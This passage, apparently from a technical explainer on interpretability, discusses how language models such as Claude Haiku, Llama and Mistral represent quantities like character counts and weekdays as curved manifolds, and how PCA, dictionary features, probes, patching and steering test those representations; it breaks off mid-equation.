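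The variance of a long random walk along component $k$ falls as $1/k^2$, so the first component holds 61% of the variance and the first six hold 91%. Haiku's six components hold 95%. The fact that its 150 averages fit into six dimensions with little loss therefore hardly distinguishes the count from a random walk on its own. The close fit of the Fourier components doesn't help either, because waves fit a random walk just as well.

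Neuroscientists have faced this problem for longer. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss work by M. Shinn on "phantom oscillations". PCA produces these from brain signals that are smooth or slightly shifted in time, even if nothing in the signals oscillates. Dyer and Kording also note that very different data sets can share the same principal components, and that jPCA, a method for finding rotations in neural activity, has found rotations where there were none.

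PCA only rotates the data and drops some coordinates, so a straight line stays straight and any bend in the projection was already in the data. However, regular waves do not show that the network uses a helix or a periodic code.

### Checks that separate the two

The order of the frequencies can sometimes help distinguish a real curve from an artefact. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes the signature of phantom oscillations as one frequency per component, with lower frequencies explaining more variance. In its own networks, trained on nuclear physics data, the first two components of the proton-number embeddings separate even from odd. Alternation between even and odd is the highest frequency possible on whole numbers, so smoothness alone would put it last. The order doesn't help with character counts, because slow waves would come first whether the cause was the resolution argument,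 the word statistics or the artefact.

Work on how language models represent numbers needs the same care. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found wave-like components in the number embeddings of most of the models it plotted, but little regularity in OLMo 2 32B. So an ordered list does not always produce waves, because its vectors must also vary smoothly. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that the representations have a sparse Fourier transform, meaning that a few frequencies account for most of the pattern, and it reads numbers from the layers of six models with probes built on sine waves. The sparsity confirms that the waves are there, but each principal component of a random walk is also a nearly pure wave, so which frequencies dominate is more informative than how few there are.

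A shuffled control assigns the counts to tokens at random and repeats the averaging and the PCA. If waves still appear, the procedure is producing them. This control rules out little besides chance. If the words in a line change gradually from start to end, shuffling removes that pattern along with any effect of the count, so waves would appear only in the real data even if the model did not represent the count.

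A smoothed control is a stricter test. You run the same analysis on random paths with the same number of points and the same similarity between neighbours as the real curve. The real curve has to differ from them in some respect, such as the share of variance in six dimensions.

Another control is to run the analysis on a network before training. *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory* (2026) reports that in trained speech models, the hidden states go almost once around a circle between the start and end of a word, whatever the word's duration. Untrained HuBERT, one of the models, also traced a rough circle, though it was flatter and went slightly too far round. An untrained Whisper encoder and the raw sound spectrum did not. Some of HuBERT's circle therefore comes from its architecture and the input, and only the difference between the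 trained and untrained versions is due to learning.

Distances in the full space don't depend on PCA, and they give better evidence that the bend in Haiku's curve is real. On a random walk, the inner product between two centred points falls steadily as the points move apart, so the similarity can't go from positive to negative and back to positive. The cosine similarities between Haiku's average hidden states do return to positive. Its curve therefore turns back towards directions it has already passed near, which a random walk does not explain.

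However, ringing would also appear if the averages followed some other property of the text that varied smoothly with the count and occupied a few dimensions. Only interventions can show that the model relies on the count, but deleting the whole six-dimensional subspace would disrupt line breaking whether the path inside it were a helix or a simple arch. A claim about the curve's shape therefore also needs the full-space distances.

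## Finding curves without knowing the variable

Plotting a centroid curve requires a variable with known values, so it can't help someone who doesn't yet know which variable a model represents. The Anthropic team got its first evidence of character counting from a dictionary trained without labels on Haiku's hidden states. Such a dictionary splits a curve into pieces, which some recent methods try to reassemble.

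### How a dictionary covers a curve

A sparse autoencoder has a dictionary of directions $d_1, d_2, \ldots$, usually many more than the hidden state has dimensions. An encoder computes how active each direction is, and a decoder adds the active ones up:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat x = b_d + \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

The ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on activity, $\|x - \hat x\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$, so only a few directions are active on each token. A crosscoder does the same for several layers at once. A dictionary feature is a direction together with its activity.

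Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained small autoencoders on points from a circle of radius 1. Four directions at right angles are enough to reconstruct every point, but a point halfway between two of them needs 0.71 of each, a total activity of 1.41. With eight evenly spaced directions, the total at the halfway point is 1.08, and with 24 it is 1.01. The penalty on total activity therefore favours tiling, in which many directions are spread around the circle and each is active only on the arc near it.

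### The ten character-count features

The Haiku dictionary is a crosscoder with ten million features. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that two features active on "called", the last word of the aluminum prompt, seemed to depend on position in the line. One was active at counts of roughly 35 to 55 and the other at roughly 45 to 65. To find more, they computed every feature's average activity at each count. Ten features had smooth profiles that varied strongly with the count.

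Two of the ten features are active at most counts, and three at some. As the count grows, one feature's activation falls while the next one's rises. The features for larger counts also cover wider ranges, which fits the centroid curve, where larger counts are closer together.

The team then rebuilt each hidden state from these ten features alone and averaged the results at each count. The rebuilt path runs close to the original 150 averages, with slight kinks near the ten directions. Ten directions are enough because the relative activity of neighbouring features indicates where a count falls between them.

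Gurnee and colleagues compare the features to place cells, neurons that each fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings, such as one stretch of a straight track. The features' widening ranges also resemble the way brains represent numbers, with less precision for larger ones. The team grants that the analogies are imperfect. Unlike place cells, which are part of the animal's brain, the ten features belong to a second network that the researchers trained to describe Haiku, so their existence doesn't imply that Haiku itself divides the count into ten stretches.

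### Searching a dictionary for circles

The team could easily collect the ten features once they suspected that the count mattered. Engels and colleagues search without first guessing which variable matters. They argue that if a dictionary had only two directions for a two-dimensional feature, both would have to be active together, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Training should instead produce many directions in the same plane, each similar to its neighbours.

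They therefore compute the cosine similarity between every pair of directions and link the pairs above a threshold. Each connected group is a cluster, so directions on opposite sides of a circle can end up in the same cluster through a chain of similar neighbours. They also use spectral clustering, a standard alternative. Next, they rebuild the hidden states from one cluster at a time, leaving out tokens on which none of its features is active. Finally, they project the rebuilt points onto pairs of successive principal components and run two tests for whether the feature splits into simpler ones.

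The separability test rotates the plane and measures the mutual information between the two coordinates, meaning how much knowing one reveals about the other. If some rotation brings it close to zero, the feature is probably two independent ones. On a circle, knowing one coordinate narrows the other to two values at every rotation. The mixture test looks for the thin straight band that contains the most points. If two features never occur together, many points fall in such a band because their value for one of the features is zero. A thin band across a circle contains few points.

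Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 clusters from GPT-2 by combining the two tests. The clusters for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century, which they had already picked out by eye, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Combining the tests differently moved months down to 105th. The ranking helps shorten a list, but someone still has to look at the plots. The circles usually appear in the second and third components, because the first reflects the feature's strength.

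Prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is" test whether models compute with the circles. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give, even though it has the circles. So a clean circle doesn't mean a model can do arithmetic with it.

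To intervene, they fitted a linear map from the top five principal components of the hidden states at the day's token to a circle, with each day at its own angle. They then moved a hidden state's point on the circle to another day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the models' answers almost as much as replacing the entire hidden state. When they placed points elsewhere in the plane, Mistral's answer depended on the angle, as expected if the angle encodes the day.

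The fitted map uses the names of the days, so this experiment did not test the dictionary's own circle. A second experiment tested it using the weekday plane that clustering had found at layer 8 of Mistral. The measure was the original answer's score minus the target answer's score, so a negative number means that the intervention put the target ahead. At layer 8, a map fitted to the principal components gave −2.58 and a map fitted within the dictionary's plane gave −2.01. The dictionary-plane map carried over better to layer 6, where it gave −2.32, while the principal-component map gave 0.03, leaving the two answers about level. Clustering had found the dictionary's plane without labels, but placing the days on the circle still required them.

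Mistral also places "very early on Monday" between Sunday and Monday, and "very late on Monday" between Monday and Tuesday. This is better evidence of a continuous circle than seven separate points in the right order would be.

Engels and colleagues found few other features that they could interpret, and they don't know why. There may be few to find, the clustering may miss them, or most may need more than two dimensions. Their tests examine one plane at a time, so a curve like Haiku's character count would appear only in separate projections.

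### Whether one curve could fill a dictionary

If more directions always reduce the penalty, a larger dictionary might use most of its additional features to tile common curves more finely and never reach rarer features. Michaud and colleagues work out when this would happen. Suppose the $i$th most common feature of the data occurs with frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and its loss falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ dictionary features cover it. The best allocation gives the $i$th feature a share proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features that a dictionary of size $N$ represents at all grows only as

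$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times as large represents only five times as many features. A single manifold can cause the problem. In one simulation where the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were on-or-off features, a dictionary with 100 million entries represented only 3 million features.

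Nobody knows the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Michaud and colleagues sorted the features of some Gemma dictionaries by how often they fire, measured slopes between −0.57 and −0.74, and suggested an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative. For another estimate, which they call highly speculative, they used exponents of 0.07 and 0.34 from the rate at which language models improve with size.

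The danger also looks smaller for curves than for higher-dimensional manifolds. The value of $\beta$ near 0.05 comes from spheres in six to eight dimensions. On a circle, the extra activity at the halfway points falls roughly as $1/n^2$, so adding directions beyond a few dozen gains little. Michaud and colleagues are unsure how this changes for a curve that ripples through many dimensions. A longer curve has room for more tiles, but the gain from each additional tile should still shrink quickly.

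They think the strongest argument against the worry comes from variation in a feature's strength. When they let the distance from the origin vary between 0.5 and 2, tiling stopped at about two dictionary features per dimension, one for each end of each axis. A likely reason is that the encoder uses a threshold to pick out an arc. A threshold just low enough to detect a point at distance 0.5 lets in an arc about 150° wide at distance 2, so a feature can't stay selective at every strength.

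This result also makes circles harder to find, because a dictionary that contains only the two ends of each axis has no chain of similar neighbouring directions to cluster. The weekday tokens fall into seven separate groups, which may be why the dictionary learned directions that clustering could find.

Gurnee and colleagues answer this worry with evidence from Haiku. They trained dictionaries of three sizes, and the count features covered very similar ranges in all three, with the same gradual widening. They suggest that the start of the line anchors the pattern. Larger dictionaries may still add features that split a range of counts by line width, like the three described earlier, but those features represent something besides the count.

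Ten features for a six-dimensional curve is close to the limit of two per dimension, but the features are arranged differently. With two features per axis, about six would be active at any one count, whereas Haiku has two or three active. The strength of the count may vary little, since every token in a line has a count, and this would make the curve more like the circle of fixed radius. The Haiku result is good evidence against runaway tiling for this variable, but it comes from one curve in one model.

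Michaud and colleagues looked for runaway tiling in Gemma Scope, a public set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. Fine tiling would leave many directions almost parallel to their nearest neighbours, but few were at the middle layer they examined in Gemma 2 2B. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 directions with a neighbour at cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one dictionary they checked, each such neighbour was dead, meaning it never fired in more than 250 million tokens. Many of the live directions in these pairs fired on single digits or letters. The researchers wonder whether training had begun to tile a curve there and then shut down directions that came too close together.

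### The cost of describing a curve in pieces

Even without runaway tiling, a description in terms of dictionary features is longer than it needs to be. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length a complexity tax. If ten features cover the count and another ten cover the line width, describing an attention head that compares the two takes 100 pairwise interactions. The same head can also be described accurately in geometric terms, as rotating one curve to line up with another.

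The individual features are also hard to recognise. Before testing them on synthetic text, the team had dozens that seemed related to line breaks and could not clearly tell them apart by reading examples of where each one fired. The team then found the curves by hand and called for methods that could find them automatically.

### Grouping features by when they fire

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) propose a method for finding curves without knowing the variable. They distinguish two ways a dictionary can represent a curve. In capture, a small fixed group of directions spans the curve's subspace and reconstructs every point. In tiling, different directions cover different stretches of the curve. They find that real dictionaries often mix the two in a pattern they call dilution, where many redundant features are active at each point,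 some selective and some not.

They prove that an ideal encoder will capture a manifold in a $k$-dimensional subspace if $k$ of the dictionary's directions span the subspace, reconstruction is accurate, and every two directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity below $1/(2k-1)$. For a curve in a six-dimensional subspace, this limit is about 0.09, so the six directions that capture the curve are nearly perpendicular, and clustering by similarity would put them in different groups. This is an example of Bhalla and colleagues' objection to Engels and colleagues' method, that grouping similar directions may not be enough to find a manifold.

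Their alternative ignores the directions and looks at which features fire together. They record each feature as on ($s_i = 1$) or off ($s_i = 0$) for each input and fit an Ising model, originally a model of magnets:

$$P(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j\Big).$$

Here $h_i$ accounts for how often feature $i$ is on, and $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly features $i$ and $j$ occur together or exclude each other, given the rest of the model. Capture produces positive couplings within a group, while tiling produces negative ones because the features for the end of a line are off when the count is near the start. Groups of strongly coupled features are candidates for manifolds.

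Bhalla and colleagues tested this with a dictionary of 512 features on artificial data, made by adding together a few known manifolds in 128 dimensions. Capture worked best when about four features were active per input. Having fewer active features split the manifolds across unrelated groups, and having many more caused dilution. Even outside the best range, the couplings formed blocks that matched the true manifolds, and decoding one block at a time recovered their shapes without labels. In a language model, the method found both curves that the team already knew from labelled data and some new ones.

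The artificial test gives stronger evidence because the right answer was known. Negative couplings don't always indicate a curve, since features for different dog breeds also exclude each other but don't lie along a curve. Bhalla and colleagues call this kind of search unreliable because many dictionary features respond to more than one thing, but they consider it the best option until there is a better kind of dictionary.

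### Scoring candidate shapes

Labels make the search easier, even if the researcher doesn't know the shape of the curve. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva et al., 2025) compares candidate shapes by how well each fits the hidden states. A candidate is a rule for the distance $d(y_i, y_j)$ between two labels. For example, if dates run from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December, a straight line puts those two days at distance 1, while a circle puts them at distance 0. The circle puts 1 January and the middle of the year at distance 2.

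For each rule, the method finds the linear map $W$ that makes distances between projected hidden states match the rule as closely as possible. It then computes the stress on data held back from the fit,

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j}\big(\|Wx_i - Wx_j\| - d(y_i,y_j)\big)^2}{\sum_{i<j} d(y_i,y_j)^2},$$

and the shape with the lowest stress wins. The seven candidates were a line, a half-circle, logarithmic versions of both, two kinds of circle, and separate clusters with no order.

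Tiblias and colleagues applied this to short questions about time in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Dates usually formed a circle, while durations and frequencies such as "every three weeks" fitted a logarithmic line. The shape also depended on the question. Given the same sentences about birthdays, the representations at the end of the prompt formed a circle when the question was who was born first, and clusters when it was who was born in spring. The researchers say the logarithmic compression might come from their data, because they had spaced the durations roughly logarithmically.

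They also added noise to the subspaces they had found in a three-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy fell even when the subspace had only two dimensions, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is evidence that the model uses the subspaces they found, but it doesn't show which shape within them matters.

Several shapes often scored almost equally well, and the team needed 500 rounds of resampling to separate them. The team suggests that models may keep several geometries at once. A simpler explanation is that one curve can have several projections. The six-dimensional curve $\gamma$ contains a perfect circle in its first two coordinates, and a half-circle viewed from a suitable direction is almost an evenly spaced line. A low stress therefore shows that the hidden states have a projection of that shape, but the full curve may have more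 bends. None of the seven candidates is a rippled curve like the one for Haiku's character count.

### Learning the shape from labels

The Manifold Probe, which Modell used to find the curve for release years in Llama 2 7B, needs labels but no list of shapes. For labelled values $z_i$ and hidden states $x_i$, it chooses each function $f$ and its linear prediction $w\cdot x + b$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \big(f(z_i) - w\cdot x_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda_w\|w\|^2 + \lambda_f\!\int f''(z)^2\,dz.$$

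The last term discourages functions that wiggle more than the data justify. The function must have mean 0 and variance 1, since otherwise $f = 0$ would be a perfect solution. For fixed penalties, solving a single eigenvalue problem gives all the functions. If $u_k$ is the hidden-state direction for function $f_k$, the estimated curve is $\sum_k u_k f_k(z)$.

The same procedure works for a surface. Modell fitted functions of latitude and longitude together for 17,381 places in the United States. Rotating the first 32 functions concentrated many of them on single states, so a linear map can roughly separate those states. For time, adding vectors that follow the curve moved Llama's answers about the release dates of songs, films and books towards a chosen year.

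Anything else in the text that varies with the labelled variable distorts the probe's curve, just as it distorts a centroid curve. The other methods have different blind spots:

| Method | What the researcher supplies | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering directions (Engels and colleagues) | A dictionary | Curves captured by nearly perpendicular directions |
| Grouping by joint activity (Bhalla and colleagues) | A dictionary and a record of when its features fire | Curves whose features also respond to other things |
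| Supervised multi-dimensional scaling (Tiblias and colleagues) | Labels and candidate shapes | Shapes that are not on the list |
| Manifold Probe (Modell) | Labels and a limit on wiggliness | Abrupt changes, which the penalty smooths out |

The two dictionary methods return an unnamed group of features, so researchers have to guess the variable from the text that activates the features. If they guess a quantity such as a count or a date, they can test the guess with labelled data. For a concept with no obvious scale, it is harder to tell a real curve from a group of features that merely tend not to fire together.

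## Testing whether the model uses the curve

A toy network from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates how a probe can read a variable from a place that the rest of the network ignores. It has three hidden units and copies its input to its output:

$$x \;\mapsto\; (h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x,\ 0,\ x) \;\mapsto\; 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

A probe on $h_1$ recovers $x$ perfectly, yet changing $h_1$ does nothing to the output, because its outgoing weight is zero.

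A transformer can carry unused information in the same way. One layer may write something to the residual stream that no later layer reads, or a variable may be decodable only because it correlates with another that the model uses.

### Deleting the subspace

The crudest test of whether the model uses a variable is ablation, which deletes part of the hidden state. If the columns of $U$ are $k$ perpendicular unit directions, ablating them turns $x$ into $x - UU^\top x$. At one early layer of Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues ablated the top $k$ principal components of the average hidden states for each character count, and random $k$-dimensional subspaces for comparison. They measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the actual next token. Ablating the count components raised the loss markedly where the next token was a line break, and had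 little effect elsewhere.

The random subspaces are a weak control. In a stream of 3,000 dimensions, a random six-dimensional subspace holds on average 0.2% of a hidden state's squared length, so deleting it removes almost nothing. A stronger control would delete six dimensions that hold as much variance as the curve's subspace but track some other variable. The split by next token is better evidence, because general damage to the model would have hurt other predictions too.

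A subspace found using one feature can also contain others, and deleting the subspace deletes them all. Gurnee and colleagues think this is less of a problem here, because features share dimensions most easily when each is rarely active, and the count is active on nearly every token.

Ablation shows that line breaking depends on something in the subspace, but not that the subspace represents a count. Setting the subspace to zero doesn't give Haiku a different count, so the test can't show whether Haiku would change its line breaks to match one.

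### Changing the count

Patching replaces part of a hidden state with values from other inputs. For the aluminum prompt, Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for the true count, 42, and added the average for another count $c$:

$$a_{\text{patched}} = a - \mu_{42} + \mu_c.$$

Everything else about the token stays in $a$. They made this change at three adjacent early layers, presumably because several layers contribute to the count and a change at one layer alone might be partly undone by the next. They patched the last two tokens, "also" and "called", since Haiku's position features on both fed into the prediction. To keep the two consistent, they set the count on "also" six lower than the count on "called". (The true gap, with the space, is seven, but the difference is small compared with the error of the probes.)

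If Haiku uses the count, changing it from 42 to 35 with a patch should make "aluminum" fit on the line and lower the probability of a line break. Gurnee and colleagues tested many values of $c$, both with the full difference $\mu_c - \mu_{42}$ and with only its component in the six-dimensional subspace. That component alone was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line.

This is stronger evidence than the ablation because we can predict from the count which way the output should move. However, it comes from a single prompt, and $\mu_c - \mu_{42}$ includes anything else in the text that varies with the count. Gurnee and colleagues ran the same pair of experiments on Haiku's estimate of the characters left. Engels and colleagues had earlier run similar experiments by patching weekday circles.

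Patching also provides little evidence about the curve's shape. It moves a hidden state from one average to another, so it could work just as well if the 150 averages lay in the six-dimensional subspace in no particular order. Testing the shape requires comparing different routes from one value to another.

### Along the curve or straight across

Steering means changing a model's hidden states while it runs to push its output in a chosen direction. The usual method adds a multiple of the difference between two averages, $x + \alpha(\mu_B - \mu_A)$, which moves the hidden state along a straight line.

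That line strays further from the curve when the move is longer. Suppose the seven weekdays are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the line from Monday to Tuesday is 0.90 from the centre, so it's still close to the circle. The midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre, where little of the weekday signal is left.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes on a variable with a measurable effect on the output. They gave Llama 3.2 1B a list of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. This model has one token for each number from 0 to 999, so its next-token probabilities form a distribution over numbers. After about 100 numbers, that distribution closely matches the one that produced the list. The hidden states trace a curve as the mean goes from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed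 at 100, and another curve as the standard deviation goes from 20 to 200 with the mean fixed at 500. The paper calls these curves belief manifolds, where a belief is the model's implicit estimate of the mean and standard deviation.

They then tried to move the output from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500 without changing its standard deviation. Going halfway along the straight line towards the average for 700 moved the mean, but the standard deviation rose well above 100. Moving along a smooth curve fitted through the averages for the means in between kept the standard deviation near 100.

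It isn't obvious that the straight line should fail here. Sarfati and colleagues describe the steering for last-layer hidden states, where each number's score is a linear function of the state apart from a final normalisation. Ignoring that step, the log-probability of a number $n$ at the halfway point is the average of its values at the two ends, up to a constant. For two exact normal distributions with the same $\sigma$,

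$$-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(n-300)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{(n-700)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right] = -\frac{(n-500)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant},$$

which is the intended distribution, with no extra spread. So the side effect has to come from the normalisation or from outputs that are not quite normal. The tails are a likely culprit. If the model gives numbers far from the mean a little too much probability, the averaging spreads that excess over the whole range.

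The model also produces a wide distribution without steering. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the list from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 after 1,000 numbers, the output's mean adjusted quickly, but its standard deviation jumped and took about 300 tokens to settle. Steering along the straight path is a poor way to change the mean alone, but the resulting outputs may resemble the model's usual response to conflicting evidence.

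Steering with probes had mixed results. Adding the difference between the probe vectors for 700 and 300 again widened the output. Changing the probe direction smoothly kept the spread steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500. Sarfati and colleagues also could not combine the two curves by adding a step along the mean curve to a step along the standard-deviation curve, because the sum missed the true averages. A path fitted at one standard deviation may therefore have side effects at another. They found similar curves in other Llama, LFM and OLMo models, using lists of numbers in every case.

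In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) ran the comparison in Llama 3.1 8B on four kinds of question, such as which day comes four days after Monday. At layer 28, they averaged the hidden states for each correct answer and fitted a curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve through the model's average output distributions. For every pair of answers, they then moved the hidden state from one average to the other, either along the first curve or in a straight line.

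Steering along the curve moved probability through the days in order, while steering along the straight line made it jump between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes outweighed any single answer. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how unnatural the outputs were by summing, over the path, the distance $-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}$ from each output distribution $p$ to the nearest distribution $q$ on the output curve. Steering along the curve reduced this total by a factor of 2.8 on average.

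| Answers | Distance from natural outputs, along the curve | Distance from natural outputs, straight line | Match of optimised path to the curve ($R^2$) | Match of straight line to the curve ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The comparison of distances is biased towards the curve because the fitted curve passes through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday on its way from Monday to Thursday, while the straight line uses only the endpoints. A fairer test would compare the curve with a chain of straight lines between neighbouring averages. That chain might do nearly as well, and then the results would support the order and position of the averages but not the smooth bends between them.

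The last two columns report a reverse test that avoids this problem. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a path along the output curve and searched for hidden states that would produce it. They optimized only for the outputs, but the paths they found were closer to the curve of hidden states than the straight lines were. Restricting the search to 32 of the principal components used to fit that curve made agreement easier, and the match for ages is still poor.

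Another experiment tested a surface instead of a curve. The model read random walks on a five-by-five grid of arbitrary words and learned from the prompt which words were neighbours. Moving along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the horizontal position on the grid and left the vertical position almost unchanged.

In all the language-model tasks, the steered variable was the answer itself. Wurgaft and colleagues list this as a limitation, because most variables of interest are intermediate quantities that the model uses to compute something else. Haiku's character count is one such quantity, and nobody has yet reported comparing curved and straight steering on it.

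Linear steering works well when the manifold has little curvature. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) placed two classes of artificial points on patches of a sphere and varied the sphere's curvature from 0.1 to 20. Their method steers along a curved path found by kernel PCA, a non-linear version of PCA. Its advantage over linear steering grew with curvature, and it was consistently better at reaching the target class above a curvature of about 8. The more curved spheres were also smaller, while the range of steering strengths stayed the same, so part of the advantage may come from linear steering overshooting. Wurgaft and colleagues also cite earlier work on concepts that lie along a line, where linear steering changes a concept's log-probability almost linearly.

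Some papers use "manifold" for something flat. In *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (Li, Guruprasad and colleagues, 2026), the manifold is a linear subspace of an attention head's outputs, and the method intervenes only when a head drifts too far into directions associated with errors. The method raised Llama's accuracy on a set of maths problems to 53.0%, compared with 50.6% for the better of two fixed steering methods. Because the subspace is flat, this result is not evidence for steering along curves.

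### When a patch creates its own effect

Interventions have a trap of their own, which the three-unit network also illustrates. Patching along a unit direction $v$ replaces only the component of the hidden state $h$ in that direction with the component from another input's hidden state $h'$:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v\cdot h' - v\cdot h)\,v.$$

Patching along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ from the input 5 into the input 1 changes the hidden state from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$. The output becomes $2\cdot2+1=5$, as if $v$ carried the input, even though the output does not depend on $h_1$ and $h_2$ is zero in every normal run. The patch works because $h_1$ differs between the inputs and $h_2$ affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call $h_1$ a disconnected direction, $h_2$ a dormant direction, and the result an interpretability illusion.

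Ablation can produce the same illusion. Deleting the component along $v$ turns $(x,0,x)$ into $(x/2,-x/2,x)$, and the output is then 0 whatever the input.

The danger is greatest when researchers choose a direction by optimising the effect of the patch, as distributed alignment search does with gradient descent. Makelov and colleagues used this method on GPT-2 with sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, where the model should predict "Mary" as the recipient. They found a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had concluded that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. An MLP's hidden layer is usually four times as wide as the residual stream it writes to, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected.

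Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend distributed alignment search, which several of them helped to develop, in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They focus on the test for an illusion, which removes the part of $v$ that the next weights ignore and repeats the patch with the remainder. If most of the effect disappears, the direction counts as illusory. In the toy network, $h_3$ plainly carries the signal, but only 20% of its effect remains under this test, so the test wrongly counts it as illusory.

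The same calculation for the illusory direction leaves 40%, so the test ranks the two directions in the wrong order in this network. Wu and colleagues say that the original code also rescales the remainder to unit length, which they expect to make matters worse. Rescaling instead restores the full effect for both directions, so the test can't tell them apart. A network with a single output is an extreme case, though, and a real MLP layer gives the test more outputs with which to distinguish the directions.

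Wu and colleagues also find the GPT-2 evidence weak. Patches in the MLP layers made the model switch to the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, though it solves the original task 91.6% of the time. Makelov and colleagues used a finer measure, the change in the difference between the two names' scores.

They disagree more deeply about what a successful patch means. Wu and colleagues regard such directions as facts about how a network represents things, not illusions. Moving along $v$ does control the toy network's output, but the network doesn't normally get its answer through $h_2$, and an explanation of its normal behaviour has to get that right. Makelov and colleagues also consider the possibility that a layer contains two subspaces that both carry the variable and normally cancel, but they find it implausible that this would be true of nearly every MLP layer between two components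 that communicate.

The Haiku patches are less likely to have this problem. Gurnee and colleagues chose the subspace from the average hidden states, without optimising any effect on the output. A dormant direction does not vary with the count, so PCA on the averages leaves it out. In the toy network, PCA would return $(1,0,1)/\sqrt2$, and patching along it gives $(5,0,5)$, a state the network reaches on its own. Gurnee and colleagues also patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider illusions less likely.

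PCA can still include disconnected directions, as it does with $h_1$. Some of Haiku's six components may therefore vary with the count without affecting line breaks, and patching the components one at a time would help identify which ones. Gurnee and colleagues also changed the text itself, inserting strings that disturb Haiku's counting, which avoids artificial hidden states. Makelov and colleagues recommend supporting a patching result with evidence about the mechanism. For Haiku, this means finding the attention heads that write the count into the subspace and the heads that read it.

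## How attention heads build the curve

Haiku's embeddings contain no running character count, so its early layers have to compute one from the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. Gurnee and colleagues traced most of this computation to a small set of attention heads in the first two layers, and they call it the most complicated mechanism in their study.

### Splitting the count among components

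The residual stream is a sum, so any linear reading of it splits exactly into one share per component. If $p_c$ is the weight vector of the probe for count $c$, then

$$p_c\cdot x = p_c\cdot e + \sum_h p_c\cdot o_h + \sum_\ell p_c\cdot m_\ell,$$

where $e$ is the token's embedding, $o_h$ is the output of head $h$ and $m_\ell$ is the output of the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in layer $\ell$. To see how well a group of heads counts, you add up only their shares and take the $c$ with the highest total as the group's estimate.

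Attention outputs affect Haiku's count representation about four times as much as the MLPs do, so Gurnee and colleagues left the MLPs out. Five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads across layers 0 and 1 reach 0.97. With the same estimate of the counts' spread as before, these scores correspond to typical errors of about 9 and 6 characters. A logistic probe on the whole hidden state after layer 1 is off by about 5 characters, so the eleven heads account for nearly all the accuracy available at that point.

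The split counts only direct contributions. A layer-1 head reads everything that layer 0 wrote, including its MLP's output, so the MLPs may matter more than their share suggests.

### Counting with one head

The computation starts from token lengths. Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's token embeddings for each length from 1 to 14 characters. The averages formed a circle in the first two principal components and oscillated along the third. These three components account for 70% of the variance. They also found layer-0 dictionary features for short, medium and long words, although some common tokens activate none of these features.

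In principle, a single head could add these lengths up. Gurnee and colleagues describe a toy version that uses the last line break as an attention sink, a default position that receives whatever attention the head doesn't spend elsewhere. Each later token gets a fixed attention weight $\alpha$, and the line break keeps the rest. The head writes nothing for the line break, and for a token of length $\ell_j$ it writes $\ell_j u$, where $u$ is a fixed direction. The output is then

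$$o = \sum_j \alpha\,\ell_j\,u = \alpha c\,u,$$

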